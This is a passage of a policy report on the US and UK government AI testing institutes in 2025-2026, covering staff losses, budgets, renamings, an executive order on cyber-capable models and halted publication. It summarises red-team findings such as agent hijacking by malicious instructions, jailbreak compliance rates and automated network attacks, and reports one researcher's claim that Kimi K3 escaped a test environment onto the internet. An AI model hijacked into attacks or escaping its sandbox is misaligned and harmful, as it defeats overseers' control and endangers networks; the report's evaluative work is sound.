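The forecast was more accurate for NIST as a whole. In *NIST Budget Update*, Szakal (2025) told NIST's advisory committee that the agency had about 420 fewer employees by May. Many had accepted offers to resign or retire early, and others were probationary staff. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that the agency had lost more than 700 posts by early 2026. That is well above the 497 in the original reports, even though few people were dismissed in March. NIST's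 Information Technology Laboratory, which works with the institute on standards, lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, leaving 289.

There appears to be no public record of how many of the institute's own staff left in 2025, who most of them were or where they went. NIST's totals cover the whole agency, so they don't show whether any of the institute's testers accepted an offer to resign. This gap matters because the institute is so small that losing even five people could end its work on a subject such as biological weapons. Kelly is the clearest example of a senior departure, and neither Insurance Journal nor Meyer named her next employer.

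At least one prominent expert, Paul Christiano, stayed. He had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Transformer's 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still gives him that title and reports a widespread view that the institute has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The profile *Paul Christiano*, from the research training programme MATS, instead calls him a technical advisor, so his role may have changed.

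The institute's budget did not collapse either. Araujo and colleagues put it at $10 million in 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts it at about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, counting up to $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan predates the change of mission, so it is weak evidence of how much the new administration valued the institute.

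### New instructions for outside researchers

The first reported change to the content of the institute's work was in its research agreement with outside partners. In 2024, the institute had set up a consortium to advise on how to measure AI safety. The consortium grew from about 200 members to about 280, according to FedScoop. In March 2025, NIST issued a new agreement for these partners. It no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members, according to a Wired report summarised by B&T, an Australian trade magazine.

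Earlier versions of the agreement encouraged researchers to find and correct biases in AI models related to gender, race, age or wealth. The new version called for reducing "ideological biases" and omitted the development of tools to track misinformation.

These instructions narrowed what the institute wanted from universities and companies, but their practical effect is uncertain. FedScoop wrote that the consortium's activities had been unclear from the start. If its members had produced little, the government lost little by changing their instructions. The new wording also applied to outside partners, so it is not evidence that the institute's own staff abandoned any test.

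### The June change of name and mission

Shortly before the announcement, Axios learned of a plan to call the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, but the final version dropped "safety". On 3 June, Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out six tasks for it.

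The institute kept much of its earlier work. It stayed inside NIST and would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also keep working with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

The department dropped most of the language of safety. In October 2024, the Biden White House had made the institute the main contact for voluntary testing of frontier models, before and after release, for "safety, security, and trustworthiness". The department's June 2025 statement made it industry's main contact for testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". The word "safety" appears in that statement only in the institute's old name, and the statement does not mention testing models before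 release, though the existing agreements could still provide for such tests. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* notes that in 2024 Kelly had also emphasised watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can tell it from real material, but the institute's new tasks do not include it.

Three additions concern foreign countries. The institute was to compare American models with those of "adversaries" and track the spread of foreign AI. It was also to look for security flaws in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden features that let an attacker take control or trigger harmful behaviour. Finally, it was to represent the US abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and help ensure American dominance of technical standards. The institute had been working with allied institutes on common methods, and it now also had to oppose some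 of their governments' rules.

The instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" could matter more in practice than the missing word. The department did not define the phrase. The institute's staff could use it to avoid speculation and spend scarce time on dangers they could measure. But a testing body is most useful as an early warning when it looks for abilities that no one has yet demonstrated, and a commerce secretary could cite the phrase to stop that work.

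Lutnick said that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The institute never had the power to limit anyone. Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick also promised that AI systems would remain secure under national security standards. Carvao read the change as a move from safety to secure innovation that kept the commitment to standards.

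### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

In July the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gave the institute a longer list of tasks. The institute was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It was also to examine Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party positions and check whether foreign AI created weaknesses in American infrastructure.

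The institute was also to support the rest of the government by writing guidelines that agencies could use to test AI themselves, holding meetings on testing twice a year, and helping to develop security standards for data centres. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it was also to help ensure that teams responding to cyberattacks had standards and tools that accounted for AI. The plan separately asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general framework for managing AI risks.

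The plan suggests that the administration still cared about dangerous capabilities. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, praised the section on frontier models for acknowledging that the most powerful systems might soon create new threats to national security. NIST began looking for outside experts to help carry out the plan, offering federal jobs and guest research posts in *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

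However, the Institute for Progress noted that the plan set out what agencies "should" do without binding them. The US institute had therefore gained tasks, but without the testing deadline and guaranteed White House readership that Biden's 2024 memorandum had provided.

The institute also lacked the money to carry out the plan. The Institute for Progress estimated that the institute would need at least $84 million a year to do everything set out in the plan and the June statement, and $26 million for a minimal version. It had about $15 million, so the more time its staff spent on data-centre standards or foreign competition, the less they had for designing tests for the next American model.

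### The evaluation of DeepSeek's models

On 30 September 2025 the institute published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, describes tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and the institute had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

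The best American model outperformed V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One of the American models also cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.

The differences in security were larger. Staff tested whether an attacker could use malicious instructions to hijack agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, followed such instructions 12 times as often on average as agents on the American frontier models. In the simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

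When the institute used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The institute could not have done this work if it had lost its testers in February. The work required private test sets, knowledge of how to attack safeguards and co-operation with other agencies. It was much broader than the institute's part of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test a year earlier. The results could help a company or agency decide whether to use DeepSeek, whose downloads had grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

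The DeepSeek evaluation is weaker evidence that the institute still had early access to models, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and the four American ones were already public. Anthropic said that both the US and UK institutes had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release in February 2025. Two people familiar with the US institute told Transformer in 2026 that it was still testing frontier models as it always had.

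The DeepSeek results also suited the institute's superiors. Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That does not make the results wrong, but publishing them did not test the institute's independence. A better test would have been a report of serious flaws in a leading American model, like the 2024 report in which the US and UK institutes described getting past Claude's safeguards. In June 2026 the administration stopped the institute from publishing any of its assessments.

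### Loss of mission or protection

People who supported the institute disagreed about what its new name meant. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". On this view, losing a word that Republicans disliked mattered little if the institute kept its staff and tests. In Congress, Young had already offered to change the name in his bill to authorise the institute, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican in the House, had planned a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

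Others saw the language as a sign of a real loss. Before the change, a former senior Commerce official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word safety might do no harm in the short term, but worried that the government would later have less insight into the most powerful models. The March research agreement supports this view, as does the June statement, which does not mention pre-release testing.

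The institute escaped the layoffs in March, three months before Lutnick changed its name, which counts against the strongest version of the argument that the new name protected it. Axios attributed the escape to Congress, industry and the staff's skills. A private promise to rename the institute may have helped, but there is no direct evidence of this. The new name could have protected it later, when the White House wrote the Action Plan and Congress set the 2026 budget, though nobody can know what would have happened if it had still been called the AI Safety Institute.

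The official description of the mission does not settle the matter either. By November 2026 the institute had been renamed again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", even though the institute's freedom to publish had changed a great deal.

The evidence from 2025 suggests that the institute kept its technical capacity but lost scope and standing. It could still build tests and find flaws, but it had given up some subjects and taken on work it lacked the money to do. The threatened layoffs, which did not happen, were a more serious danger than the new mission, because a later secretary of commerce could reverse the mission much faster than rebuild a dismissed team. Restoring the mission would be harder in the subjects the government dropped, such as bias and misinformation,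 if the researchers who worked on them have since moved to other fields.

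## The US institute in 2026: removed directors and halted publication

In 2026 the US institute lost two directors in about three months, and officials told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. An executive order in June gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, the leading role in judging which new models are dangerously good at hacking. The institute's staff kept testing frontier models, so the changes mostly reduced its influence and what the public could learn from its work.

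### Two directors in three months

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the institute, then replaced him within days. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reported for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. Transformer reports that Burns was already four days into the job and that the White House removed him. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee that examines competition with China, later wrote in a letter that Burns had served four days, citing the Washington Post (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

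These accounts agree that Burns had barely started, but differ on who made the decision. A department official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a "supply chain risk". If having worked for an out-of-favour company disqualifies candidates, the institute will find it harder to recruit, because most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for one of a few developers.

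Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* reported. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. But when the Commerce Department announced him as the institute's "next Director" in April, the statement Mitchell quoted praised his scientific leadership and did not mention a short term. Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House forced Fall out, though the department said he resigned.

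Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as the institute's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, and no appointment appears to have followed by early December. Because Raman also runs NIST, he has less time than a full-time director to argue for the institute inside the government.

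### The missing page on testing agreements

In May, under Fall, the institute announced agreements to test frontier models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Cybersecurity Dive called this the government's most significant attempt yet to get ahead of security threats from powerful AI. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the agreements and, according to Transformer, gave no explanation.

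Taking down the web page did not itself cancel the agreements, and Transformer's sources said in July that testing was continuing. But the removal made it harder for outsiders, who had never known much, to find out what the companies had promised. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the institute's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require it to tell the public about its tests.

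### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Much of it concerns the defence of government networks and infrastructure against cyberattack. Section 3 deals with new AI models that have advanced cyber capabilities, and the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. The procedure has five steps:

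1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. They had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult several other officials, including the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST's director.
2. The director of the NSA determines when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult the White House's national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order does not name the Commerce Department among those to be consulted at this step.
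3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to some banks and hospitals on 1 October. In August it asks whether the order covers the model, and the NSA's director decides that it does. The developer can then let government testers use the model from the start of September and agree with officials on which banks and hospitals should get it first. The public might get the model weeks later or never. The developer can also refuse to take part, because the order makes every step voluntary for companies and rules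 out any licensing requirement.

The 30-day maximum is short for a thorough test. At the pace the UK institute planned in 2024, government testers could finish automated tests and manual probing in that time, but would have little time for the longer trials the institute reserved for the most serious cases. A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

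The order does not mention the institute. In 2024 the Biden White House had made it the main government contact for voluntary testing of frontier models, including for cyber risks. Under the order, the NSA's director would determine which models' cyber capabilities called for special access, and three other departments would design the arrangements for giving it. The institute could influence those arrangements only through its parent agency, which the departments had to consult. BGR notes that the White House added the commerce secretary, who had not been in the May draft, to the list of those to be consulted in the signed version.

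The order left some of the institute's work unaffected. It did not cancel the institute's agreements with developers, and the classified benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, not biological or chemical risks. The order also provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order did not make clear which organisations would do the technical work of building a benchmark. The institute's testers were obvious candidates to help. In July, Transformer wrote that the institute would reportedly play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards the White House was still working out.

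### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. The institute was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources.

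The Journal presented the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

In November, ABC News still described the institute as having stopped publishing its research, although a pause "while the order is implemented" might have ended when the order's deadlines passed on 1 August.

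### The security case for secrecy

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order was meant to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the country ahead in AI. The Journal's sources linked the pause in publication to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

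The concern about cyberattacks was well founded. In April, Anthropic had given an early version of Mythos only to selected organisations, because the model could find software flaws and build working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. The order's system of trusted partners follows the same approach.

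A public report on such a model could show attackers which system to use and which of its safeguards fail. Secrecy also keeps tests useful for longer. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with the institute, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. The NSA can also compare a model's output with classified attack methods, whereas NIST describes the institute's mission as leading "unclassified evaluations". Withholding some results was also normal before 2025. The UK institute, for example, did not publish its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

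This is a good case for keeping test questions, attack methods and unfixed flaws secret, but a weaker one for withholding a model's overall score or the fact that the government has tested it. The 2024 reports showed that testers could publish scores and describe weak safeguards in general terms without giving readers instructions for an attack.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. The national cyber director's office has also declined to give the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, key documents on the voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The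 office had reached an agreement with the group in September, after a lawsuit under the freedom of information law.

### What the institute went on publishing

The halt was partial. NIST's list of the institute's news shows three evaluations since the June instruction, all of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The institute finished the first, of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. The US and UK institutes jointly published the second, of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, six days later. Fasano and colleagues note that the third, of GLM-5.3, appeared on 17 September. The US institute also published advice for developers on preparing for incidents during training and testing. By early December it was asking for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much a model helps someone do a dangerous task.

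The list does not appear to include any separate evaluation of an American model since the joint tests of late 2024, either before or after June 2026. The institute had already stopped, or nearly stopped, publishing reports like the one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before anyone told it to. The instruction may therefore have prevented fewer reports than the headlines implied, but it also stopped staff from publishing new ones just as models were becoming more dangerous.

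The institute's evaluations of Chinese models also became narrower. The AI Action Plan directed the institute to study how closely these models followed Communist Party positions and to publish evaluations "as appropriate", and its September 2025 report on DeepSeek covered this. Khanna cited news reports that the institute had stopped publishing such findings. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, security and safeguards, and the Kimi K3 report covers only cyber capabilities, which is consistent with his complaint.

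Security could explain why officials let the institute publish on Chinese models but not on American ones. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, so a public warning helps defenders and gives attackers little they could not find out themselves. A report on a closed American model could expose a weakness before its developer has fixed it. Another possible explanation is that the administration wanted to avoid embarrassing American companies. The published record is consistent with both explanations.

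### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, which gave defenders a few days' warning before anyone could run the model on their own machines.

One test, ExploitBench, required Kimi K3 to turn each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack, with partial credit for progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models tested reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

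In the other test, the model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in either test.

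The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They said the result might not carry over to real networks because the simulation had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms and always contained a route to the goal. The institutes could run only a few of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone.

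A team that had lost its main skills could not have produced this report in a week, even with British help. The text also gives average results for the American models used for comparison, without naming them. Readers can therefore learn roughly how capable the best American systems are, but not how each company's model performed.

### The letters from Congress

On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) supported the order's aims and praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, that leading developers trust the institute, and that its reports on DeepSeek had helped companies avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked them to let the institute work alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

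Budd understood the order to let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The text is ambiguous because it mentions both the sharing of assessments and the threshold for covered models, then gives the director "such a determination" without specifying which. If Budd is right, the NSA could also decide how much the companies learn from the classified tests.

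Khanna's 13 August letter to Howard Lutnick was more hostile. He asked why the administration had removed the institute's directors, taken down the documents on testing agreements and blocked its reports. He also asked how the department would measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models without a permanent director, and whether the institute would test future models for propaganda. One reason for urgency was a researcher's report that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment onto the open internet. Khanna wanted answers by 1 September.

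It is unclear whether the administration replied to either letter. The institute finished its GLM-5.2 report 12 days after Budd wrote and published it nine days later, but there is no evidence that his letter was the reason. The letters show that members of both parties wanted the institute to publish more, but they could only request this because no statute required publication.

### A new name and a line to the White House

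The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The exact date is uncertain, but NIST's general topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new wording by 30 September, and FedScoop described the institute as "recently renamed" on 28 October. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The institute's new name seems to reflect this change in vocabulary, since NIST kept its list of tasks almost unchanged.

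In November, ABC News reported a potentially more important change. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the institute's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money.

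Reporting to the White House does not by itself make a testing body less independent. Biden's 2024 memorandum also had the institute report there, but it was a written order that named who would receive the results. An informal arrangement obliges no one to read the findings and leaves no public record if someone asks for changes. Because publication has halted, outsiders also have no original report to compare with what officials later say about a model.

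### The budget

Published figures for the institute's budget differ in what they count. ABC News reports $10 million a year, which matches the appropriation from Congress. Transformer reports about $15 million for 2026, which also includes $5 million from the federal technology loan. The lower figure is a better guide to the funding the institute can count on, and the higher one to what it can spend in 2026.

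One outlet also puts the institute's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and the other at slightly more than one-sixth. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

The administration did not cut the institute's appropriation in 2026, so a funding cut does not explain its loss of influence. But its budget remains well short of the $26 million that the Institute for Progress estimated for a minimal version of its tasks. If nobody replaces the loan when it runs out, the institute will lose a third of its current budget without any decision to cut it. Members of Congress have drafted bills to raise its funding.

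### What happened to the five parts of capacity

The institute seems to have kept most of its expert staff. Paul Christiano was still there in July, and the institute completed its 21-page report on GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release. However, ABC News mentions departures, and it is unclear how many people left or what they worked on. A few resignations could matter a great deal to a team with less than a third of the UK institute's staff.

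The US institute also kept its access to models. In the Kimi K3 study, it and the UK institute tested closed American models with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. The UK institute may have arranged some of that access. Transformer noted that the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US institute. The US institute may have found fewer, or it may have shared its findings privately. Its access could still shrink if developers decide that a 30-day NSA-led review is enough government testing.

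Its institutional memory looks intact but is now less secure. Staff judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, a comparison that required comparable results for older models. They presumably keep their unpublished reports as well. But the halt in publication means that closing the institute later could destroy more of its work, because outsiders have no copies of unpublished results and the government would have to preserve them.

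The institute's tools improved. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the institute under a February 2025 agreement. The questions concern processes that could be used for good or harm, a subject the government chose. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale published these results itself, so the public learned something from the institute's work despite the halt in the institute's own publication.

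The institute's standing suffered most. In the weeks after the June order, the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The Commerce Department, which houses the institute, formally made the decision to block Anthropic's models. The institute seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the company took it offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do. Yet Transformer concluded that those tests had little influence, and that the outcome depended on a struggle between Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

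Transformer's account relies partly on other outlets' reporting about private meetings, and a test result can shape a decision without anyone mentioning it. But nobody in the government had to consult the institute before deciding, and the institute could not publish its results afterwards. A president could quickly reverse both conditions by ordering officials to consider the institute's findings and letting it publish again. The withheld reports might then come out too, which would help historians and later testers but would be too late for a hospital or bank that had to decide in 2026 whether a model was safe to use.

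## The UK institute after its change of name

The UK institute dropped "safety" from its name more than three months before the US institute did, and it gave up some subjects at the same time. Afterwards it grew and kept publishing, and by November 2026 it was briefing the prime minister. Its most serious setback came when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from it.

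### From taskforce to institute

The institute's early history is the main evidence that a state can build this kind of capacity quickly. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) traces the institute to the Foundation Model Taskforce. The government gave the taskforce an initial £100 million and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair in June 2023.

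Most of the taskforce's experts came from companies and universities. Jade Leung had worked at OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving at Google DeepMind, while Yarin Gal came from Oxford and David Krueger from Cambridge. The taskforce also paid outside specialists such as Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, so it could start some work before it had hired its own testers. Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director, later described a staff drawn from around the world, with direct experience of the frontiers of AI, in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025).

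Several things made this speed possible. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, backed the project personally, and the Bletchley summit gave it a deadline. The money was available before anyone had decided exactly how to spend it. Hogarth knew many of the people he wanted to recruit. Developers were also keen to show that they would co-operate with governments.

It took about seven months, from the taskforce's announcement to the institute's opening, to assemble a team, but full testing took longer. The institute's first detailed public report on a named model it had tested before release, the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, appeared 19 months after the government announced the taskforce. The institute had been testing models for months by then, and it spent part of the time inventing methods that a successor could copy.

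Some of these conditions could recur. A worried prime minister can find the money, and there are more people to hire than in 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a figure of 12,500 jobs in the British industry that checks AI systems, although probably only a small share of the people in those jobs could test a frontier model.

Other conditions have become less favourable for a new team. In 2023 no other government was asking to see the models first, the early tests were simpler, and many were sets of questions. A team starting today would soon need simulated computer networks, tasks that take an expert many hours, and secure systems for handling models that can carry out cyberattacks.

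### "Safety" becomes "security"

Peter Kyle, the science secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

A new team was assigned the last two. The institute would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home office, the interior ministry, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

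The institute's remit went beyond the risks posed by criminals and hostile states. A written statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), said risks might also come "from the models themselves" if nobody was directing them. It promised the institute would test models wherever they came from, whether or not their developers had released the weights.

Hogarth, who still chaired the institute, denied that much had changed. UKAuthority quoted him as saying that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". In the same article, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, was disappointed. He thought the government was turning from safety towards national security, and linked this to its refusal a few days earlier to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration.

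The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, objected instead to the UK institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. It argued that frontier models have security flaws, so using them in defence could endanger national security. On this view, an institute that works closely with the armed forces might help spread the systems it should be warning about.

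The timing of the name change also raised a question about the institute's independence. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the government announced the new name alongside an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The government was planning to work with a company whose models its institute was testing, and a minister who hopes that Anthropic's technology will improve public services has a reason to prefer favourable test results. This does not show that anyone softened a result, and the institute kept finding weaknesses in developers' models in later tests.

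Hogarth was right about the main subjects, since the government had already cited weapons risks when it opened the institute in 2023. But Birtwhistle was right that the remit had narrowed. A government testing body that leaves out bias will not notice, for example, that a widely used model gives worse advice to some groups of people. Universities and charities can study bias using public models, so the state lost less by dropping it than it would have lost by dropping the biological weapons tests.

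### Which research continued

The institute does not appear to have published staff numbers by team, so outsiders can judge the effect of the change only from what it produced. Its work on criminal misuse clearly grew, because it had no team for this before. There is no sign that it closed its work on cyberattacks, dangerous biology or loss of control (when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system). It is unknown how many researchers had worked on bias, or whether they left or took up other subjects.

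The institute continued to research AI's effects on society after dropping "safety" from its name. Its May 2025 research agenda still included these effects alongside capabilities and safeguards, according to a summary by the trade association techUK (2025). In March, the institute had also launched a fund to pay outside researchers to study how well AI systems withstand misuse.

In December 2025 the journal *Science* published a study from the AI Security Institute on how AI models persuade people. The institute lists the study among its featured work. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked with one or more of 19 models about a total of 707 political issues. The researchers compared the participants' opinions with those of control groups and checked the accuracy of the models' claims.

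Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual had less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This research concerns political speech in a broad sense, so the exclusion of "freedom of speech" was narrower in practice than it sounded.

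### What the tests found

In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of testing. According to DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour had risen from less than 5% to more than 40% in two years. The length of some cyber tasks models could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months.

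The institute later revised the cyber figure. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. With a doubling time of eight months, tasks become about 2.8 times as long in a year; with five months, they become more than five times as long. Staff could detect the change only because they had kept testing and could compare each new model with earlier ones.

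The institute also measured how long dangerous abilities take to become available to everyone. It ran cyber tests on leading closed models, which only their developers can run, and on open-weight models. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

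The gap between closed and open-weight models matters to anyone who runs a hospital network or a power grid. When a closed model shows a new ability to attack computer systems, its developer can restrict who uses it. Defenders then have time to repair their systems before a comparable open-weight model appears, but by this estimate they have a couple of months less than they used to.

The institute also tested safeguards. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that its tests had identified many vulnerabilities in developers' models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic support this claim in their 2026 safety reports, which credit the institute with several such findings. These credits are better evidence of the institute's access than a minister's praise, because a company has little reason to credit a government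 with findings it did not make.

### Money and staff

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT (2026), in its July report on the year to March, the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models since it was founded, and had access agreements with the major developers. In December 2025 the UK government (2025) called its testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

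The available figures for the two institutes compare as follows:

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Money, 2024 | around £100 million | $10 million |
| Staff, 2024 | dozens of researchers | around a dozen |
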